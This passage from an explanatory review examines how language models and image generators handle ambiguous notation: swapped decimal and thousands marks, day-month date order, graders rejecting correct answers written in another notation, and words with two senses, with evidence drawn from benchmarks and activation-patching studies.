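| Format | Decimal mark | Thousands mark | Share of numbers in sampled training text | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
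|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | Point | Comma | 63.3% | 0 | 1 |
| 922 436.38 | Point | Thin space | 8.3% | −0.991 | 0.37 |
| 922'436,38 | Comma | Apostrophe | 2.1% | −1.278 | 0.28 |
| 9,22,436.38 | Point | Comma, Indian grouping | 9.5% | −1.342 | 0.26 |
| 922 436,38 | Comma | Thin space | 10.2% | −1.460 | 0.23 |
| 922.436,38 | Comma | Point | 6.6% | −2.259 | 0.10 |

For example, if a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem in the usual format, its odds are 9 to 1. Swapping the comma and point lowers the odds to about 0.94 to 1, or a 48% chance.

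The swapped format did worst, as expected if competing readings cause errors. But replacing the thousands comma with a thin space also cut the odds to 37% of their usual level, even though a space is not also used as a decimal mark. So much of the loss probably comes from unfamiliar formatting.

Comparing the two formats that use a decimal comma with either a thin space or a point for thousands is fairer, because only the thousands mark differs. Using a point instead of a space cuts the odds by slightly more than half. Rarity alone doesn't explain this well, since models did better with the apostrophe format, the rarest of the six, than with the swapped one. Reddy and colleagues suggest that models mostly see groups of digits separated by points in internet addresses, where nobody does arithmetic with them.

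The wrong answers could show whether models misread the point. In the swapped format, where the point separates thousands, 922.436,38 + 4.359 equals 926.795,38. A model that read the second number as a little over four would get about 922,441. Reddy and colleagues put all wrong values in one category, arithmetic errors, which were the main failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o in this format. It would be worth checking how many of these errors match the totals that a misread point would produce.

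The effect of the prompt also depends on what counts as correct. In the simplest condition, the models could answer in any format. When they had to use the same format as the question, the odds of a correct answer were 0.45 times those in the simplest condition. This ratio rose to 0.93 when the prompt named the decimal and thousands marks, and to 5.4 when it gave two worked examples instead.

Adding a hint that named the marks roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with the same task without the hint. Reddy and colleagues call the effect negligible, but they are comparing it with the easier condition. If models are misreading the marks, the hint should produce this kind of improvement. However, it may have helped them write the answer in the required format rather than read the question. The examples have the same problem, since they also show the answer format.

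The study's tests of other scripts show that accuracy can fall sharply even when symbols have no obvious competing reading. The four large models converted numbers from scripts such as Devanagari and Thai into ordinary digits with average accuracy between 77% and 92%. But when they had to calculate with numbers in other scripts, their accuracy fell by an average of 66% to 87%. Listing the ordinary equivalent of each digit helped most.

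*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) found that hints had a smaller effect in translations between English and German. Across five small models, explaining the number, date and time conventions raised the average score from 50.3% to 53.3%. When the prompt also specified British English and the German of Germany, the same explanation raised the average from 49.8% to 53.8%. Only the second gain met the study's threshold for statistical significance. The best model, Qwen3-4B, scored 92.2% on numbers from English to German without hints, so many of the other models' errors may have had little to do with ambiguous marks.

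### Ambiguous dates

The date 3/6/2028 means 6 March in the United States and 3 June in most other countries. Date Format Inference, an early test that a contributor wrote for OpenAI's public Evals collection, measured how a model chooses between the two readings. The contributor's description survives in a copy of the collection, on a GitHub page with the unrelated title *update uni-finder pdf-parse-mode to v1.26*.

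Each of its 100 questions includes an ambiguous date and another that is valid only if the day comes first. In one, Jane's lecture is on 3/6/2028 and Anna's is on 25/11/2028, and the model must give the month of Jane's lecture. Since 25 can't be a month, the answer is June if both dates use the same format.

GPT-3.5 got about 30% right. Choosing an order at random would give about 50%, so the model seems to have been biased toward the American order even when the text indicated the other one. The description doesn't give the number of wrong answers that followed the American order. Accuracy improved a lot when the unambiguous date came first.

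That effect of order makes sense because each position can use only the text before it, so the model's vectors for 3/6/2028 can't reflect a later date. The model has to combine the two dates when it answers. If the unambiguous date comes first, it can influence the reading of the other date from the start.

GPT-3.5 is now very old. GPT-4 probably made some errors too, because OpenAI accepted this test after saying it would probably reject tests on which GPT-4 scored above 90%. No one seems to have published results for current models.

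Working out whether the day or the month comes first in a numeric date isn't hard. *Extending an Information Extraction tool set to Central and Eastern European languages* describes a rule-based system from the early 2000s that first checks whether one of the numbers is too large to be a month. If that doesn't settle the order, the system looks for a clearer date elsewhere in the document, and if there is none, it defaults to putting the day first.

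Two newer and larger tests of dates accept both day-first and month-first order, so they don't measure which one a model prefers. One question in *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) is what date falls 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. The answer is 18 November 1997 if the starting date is 5 April and 17 December 1997 if it is 4 May, and the grader accepts either. Kaye also accepted both orders for dates in translations.

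This is fair to the models, since the questions don't specify an order. But the researchers could also have recorded which reading each answer used and checked whether it changed with the language of the question, or with a mention of New York or London.

Language models make errors with dates even when the order is unambiguous. *DateLogicQA* (2024) tested 12 models on questions about dates in various formats. The models did best when the month was written as a word, but still answered only 57% of those questions correctly. They did worst, at 31%, with formats that gave the day of the year instead of a month and day.

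The Evals test is also only indirect evidence about 9.11, because both readings it tests are dates. It shows that a model can adopt one reading despite a clue to the other, but not that it can adopt a date reading over a decimal one. That part of the hypothesis still depends mainly on the Llama experiment, which gave it little support. A behavioural test could put 9.8 and 9.11 in texts full of dates, then ask a model which is the larger decimal. If date readings interfere, the model should be less accurate than with texts of the same length about measurements.

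### Correct answers that graders reject

Notation can also cause errors in grading. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested five open models on word problems that gave the same quantities in different ways, such as 0.5 and 1/2, or 8230 and 8.23 × 10³. The prompt asked for a number and a unit but didn't specify a notation for the number. The grading program accepted 1.494e4, a common computer notation for 14,940, but rejected the same value written as 1.494 × 10^4.

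Atta-Duncan then converted answers from the second notation to the first and reran the same grader. The table shows the results for 1,000 problems in scientific notation. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B are the same model compressed by different amounts.

| Model | Original score | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .347 | .985 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | .145 | .902 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | .226 | .886 |
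| GPT-OSS-20B | .017 | .988 |
| Mistral Small 4 | .005 | .996 |

The grader had rejected 971 correct answers from GPT-OSS-20B. Anyone who saw only the model's original score of .017 might have concluded that it couldn't understand scientific notation. Most of the larger Qwen model's remaining failures were answers that reached the length limit. Without those answers, its two versions scored .986 and .996.

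A test that compares 9.11 and 9.8 could mark correct answers wrong if its grader accepted "9.8" but not "9.80" or the German "9,8". Chen and Liu mostly avoided this by asking for a final "true" or "false", and counted the 0.3% of unreadable answers separately. Reddy and colleagues accepted any number format in their simplest condition, but in stricter conditions they marked a correct value wrong if its format didn't match the question's.

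Better formatting doesn't always come with more correct answers. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested models on calendar calculations, including times when clocks change. Explaining the required format to Microsoft's Phi-4 raised the share of properly formatted answers from 74.6% to 97.8%, but the share of correct answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. The benchmark's answer key used two notations for time intervals, so its grader had to treat them as equivalent.

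Atta-Duncan also found errors that the correction didn't remove. When problems gave quantities in smaller units, such as centimetres instead of metres, Mistral Small 4 scored only .699. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model must give the total in metres. It correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres, then gave the answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. Of its 301 wrong answers on these problems, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000, and a grader that checked only the format would have accepted them.

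## Words with two senses

Words, like numerals, can be ambiguous. "Bank" can mean a riverbank or a financial institution, and a model has to use context to tell which. If competing readings are a general cause of error, they should cause errors with words too. Llama answered that "berry" contains no "rs", and its answer changed when a user suppressed neurons related to rupees. This may be an example, but it is a single case.

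### Moving a sense between sentences

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, traced how GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-32B separate the senses of words such as "bank", "mine" and "pitcher". They took pairs of sentences that use a word in different senses and used activation patching to copy the word's activation after a given layer from one sentence into the other. They then counted how many of the patched sentence's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the activation came from.

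They also measured the cosine distance between the two activations, which is 0 when they point in the same direction. The table shows the results for words with unrelated meanings. The two measures come from different sets of sentences.

| Model | Layers | Distance between activations | Matching tokens after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Early | 0.07 | 34% |
| | Middle | 0.22 | 77–79% |
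| | Late | 0.17 | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Early | 0.48 | 28–34% |
| | Middle | 0.55 | 73–78% |
| | Late | 0.48 | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Early | 0.38 | 23–24% |
| | Middle | 0.63 | 66–69% |
| | Late | 0.42 | 95% |

Patching early layers had little effect. The researchers allowed the two sentences in a pair to share up to 40% of their most likely tokens before any patching, so the early-layer results may show no effect at all. Patching middle layers transferred most of the other sentence's predictions.

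The late-layer figures are less informative than they look. If the model makes its prediction at the patched position, a patch near the end replaces almost everything that determines the prediction, so the overlap must approach 100%.

The title refers to a different pattern, in which the two activations moved closer together in late layers while the predictions the researchers read from them moved further apart. This can happen because cosine distance depends on every direction, but the choice of the next word may depend on only a few.

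In an invented example, a model's activations are (10, 1) in one sentence and (10, −1) in another. Their cosine distance is 0.02 because they share a large first component. But if the model multiplies the second component by 5 to decide between "river" and "money", the score difference is +5 in one sentence and −5 in the other. The model then favours "river" in one sentence and "money" in the other, each by about 148 to 1.

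Some of the example sentences are a problem for the experiment, such as the pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The clue comes too late to affect the activation at "bank", so that activation is identical in both sentences and swapping it can't change anything. The measured effects must come from pairs where the clue comes first, as in "the glass pitcher" and "the best pitcher", or from patches at a later word, which would move the clue instead of the ambiguous word.

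Other pairs differ in grammar as well as meaning. "Mine" is a pronoun in "This book is mine now" and a noun in "This gold is from a mine now", so a model could predict different next words based on the grammatical difference alone.

The study shows normal disambiguation, not errors. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model already made different predictions, and they didn't check whether the unused sense remained active. Their results show that a model can give one string two meanings, which the competing-readings hypothesis requires, but they don't show that the wrong meaning ever determines its prediction.

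### When the wrong sense wins

Models sometimes choose the wrong sense of a word. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) gives an example in which Google's Gemini treated a bank as a riverbank in one reply and the same bank as a financial institution in the next.

One test of such errors uses clues for both senses of 20 ambiguous words. For example, one prompt mentions a fishing rod and then a bank. The model must say whether the bank is a geographical feature and, in a separate run, whether it is a financial institution. It gets credit only if both answers are right, so random guessing would score 25% and always saying "yes" would score 0%. This scoring avoids the problem in Singhvi's decimal test, where a bias towards "Yes" looked like partial knowledge.

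The researchers then added up to five unrelated sentences to the prompt, and Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell sharply even though the clue was still there. This is closer to the 9.11 error than anything in the patching study, because the model can use the clue in a shorter prompt but fails to use it in a longer one.

Lepori and colleagues attribute the errors to timing. Across its layers, the model has to use the clue to settle the sense of "bank" and, at the same time, move information from "bank" to the words of the question. If it moves the information too early, those words receive an unsettled or wrong sense, and later corrections to "bank" don't reach the answer.

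In Gemma, the eventual answer became detectable around layer 20, roughly halfway through the model. Blocking attention to the clue lowered accuracy, and blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised it, but only in about the first half of the layers. The representation of the ambiguous word was less settled on questions the model got wrong.

If so, a wrong reading may outweigh the right one because the right one comes too late, not because it is weaker overall. The blocking experiments show that the clue has to act early, but they don't separate lateness from weakness very well, since unrelated sentences could also weaken the clue by drawing attention away from it. For decimals, one test based on the timing account is to put unrelated text between a cue such as "metres" and the numbers. If errors return, having a cue in the prompt isn't enough.

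Unrelated sentences also made the model worse at a set of prompts without an ambiguous word. In these, the researchers told the model that Egypt had renamed its capital from Cairo to Beirut, then asked for the capital's name. The problem may therefore be a general difficulty with using context.

Some evidence suggests that language models favor the more common of a word's two senses. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on "may" and "must", which can express permission or obligation, or how likely something is. Larger models trained on general text did better on each word's more common sense and tended to prefer it. More context helped these models substantially, while small models trained on limited text didn't reliably distinguish the senses. Older models showed a similar pattern with redefined symbols.

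### Stored facts against the prompt

Earlier research on competition inside language models looked at facts. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as that the iPhone was developed by Google, followed by the same sentence without its last word. The model could copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. The study is also a chapter of Jin's doctoral thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2024).

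GPT-2 Small favoured the word in the prompt 96% of the time. Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, favoured the stored fact in about 30% of cases. The researchers sorted the 10,000 prompts into ten equal groups by the similarity of the two candidate words. The more similar the words were, the more often the stored fact won. For Pythia-6.9B, it won almost 45% of the time at the highest similarity.

In these prompts, two answers compete, not two readings of one symbol. "iPhone" means the same phone whether the model writes "Apple" or "Google", whereas with 9.11 the answer depends on what the characters stand for. The prompts begin with "Redefine", but they don't give a symbol a new meaning as the Redefine task does.

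The model may not be treating the false statement as new information. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated most of the experiments, though not the similarity test. When they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, the stored fact's share in GPT-2 rose from 5% to 49.8%. Replacing "Redefine" with words such as "Review" or "Assess" had little effect, and the share stayed between 1.9% and 6.4%. Much of the original effect therefore came from the model completing a repeated sentence.

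They also found flaws in the data that could affect the similarity result. Many prompts ask which company made a product whose name contains the answer, such as the Honda Aviator. The names of two car makers are also likely to count as similar words. The model may have given the stored fact more often in the high-similarity groups partly because the prompt contained it.

Ortu and colleagues traced much of the competition to a few attention heads. In GPT-2, two heads mainly lowered the copied word's score rather than raising the stored fact's. Multiplying these heads' attention to the copied word by five increased how often the model gave the stored fact from 4% to 50%.

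This was much harder in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues raised the stored fact's share only from 15% to 22%, either by switching off the head that most favoured the copied word or by strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact.

### Two senses in one picture

A language model chooses one word at a time, so its output usually shows only one reading of an ambiguous word, but an image generator can show both. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, gave 17 prompts containing an ambiguous word or phrase to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and generated 12 images for each. Both senses appeared in 164 of the 204 images, or 80%. The table shows some of the prompts.

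| Prompt | The two senses | Images showing both |
|---|---|---|
| A fan at a hot sports event | Supporter, cooling device | 12 of 12 |
| A bat is flying over a baseball stadium | Animal, baseball bat | 11 of 12 |
| date | Romantic meeting, fruit | 7 of 12 |
| A person with metal nails | Fingernails, metal fasteners | 6 of 12 |

These images are the most direct evidence that a model can act on two readings of one word at once. The researchers chose prompts that produced the effect, so the 80% doesn't measure how often it happens. Most of the prompts include context that suits both senses, and only "bass" and "date" gave double images without any context. With a more explicit prompt about a fruit bat, DALL-E 2 drew only the animal.

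Some of the extra objects may also come from the setting. A picture of a baseball stadium could include a baseball bat even if the prompt didn't mention a bat. Replacing "bat" with "owl" in the prompt would show how often this happens.

The researchers did use such controls for a related effect, in which a word changes an object it doesn't describe. The prompt "a fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish in all 12 images, while the control prompt "a fish and an ingot" produced none.

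An ambiguous word can cause errors even when it isn't in the prompt. Given the prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", DALL-E 2 drew both a crane (the bird) and a construction crane. Using just "bird" in place of the description didn't have this effect. The model seems to have linked the description to the concept of a crane, and then to the other meaning of "crane".

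White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, suggest that the vector for an ambiguous word is partly a sum of vectors for its senses. To test this on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, they first averaged the encodings of two prompts, such as "dog" and "lake". Both things appeared in 41.5% of the resulting images, but this figure covers only pairs for which the researchers had already seen the method work.

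They then estimated a direction for each sense of words such as "bat" and edited the word's vector:

edited vector = original vector − its part along the two sense directions + the wanted sense

The researchers removed any overlap between the wanted sense and the word's other sense before adding the wanted sense. This edit made the wanted sense appear more often, which supports the idea that the word's representation is a sum of its senses.

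Double images are much rarer with ordinary ambiguous words. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova et al., 2025) tested 11 image generators on 171 words, with 50 images per word from each model. Human judges found only one sense, or neither, in about 95% of the images. Each prompt was the word alone, so nothing in it supported the less common sense.

Rassin and colleagues saw fewer double images in smaller models, and White and Cotterell suggested that larger models have more room to keep unlikely senses. Kaskov and colleagues found no correlation between model size and double images, so this explanation now looks doubtful.

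Some Russian prompts become ambiguous when translated into English. The Russian word for a romantic meeting, for example, becomes "date", which can also mean a fruit or a day. In a test of 37 meanings of 17 English words, an image generator drew the wrong sense 50% of the time. Adding detail to the Russian prompt before translation reduced this to 22%.

Those errors are weak evidence about competing readings. A generator that always drew the same sense of each word would be wrong for 20 of the 37 meanings, or 54%. The translation probably removed the information needed to choose a sense, and the longer prompts preserved it.

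### Interference without a shared meaning

Two concepts can also affect each other inside a model without being readings of the same symbol. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoder features with unrelated meanings interfere in similar ways across models. Language models could identify a plausible link in meaning for only 27.7% of the shared pairs.

Interference between stored concepts could also explain the Bible-verse result in Llama. The verse neurons may push the model towards 9.11 because of how it happens to store concepts, not because it reads the number as a verse. Finding the same interference in another model wouldn't show which explanation is right, since interference that looks arbitrary can also recur across models.

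Comparing many topics would be more useful. If competing readings cause the error, the neurons that push the model hardest towards 9.11 should mostly be those for topics in which 9.11 comes after 9.8. If the interference has nothing to do with readings, neurons for topics such as cooking or birds should sometimes push just as hard.
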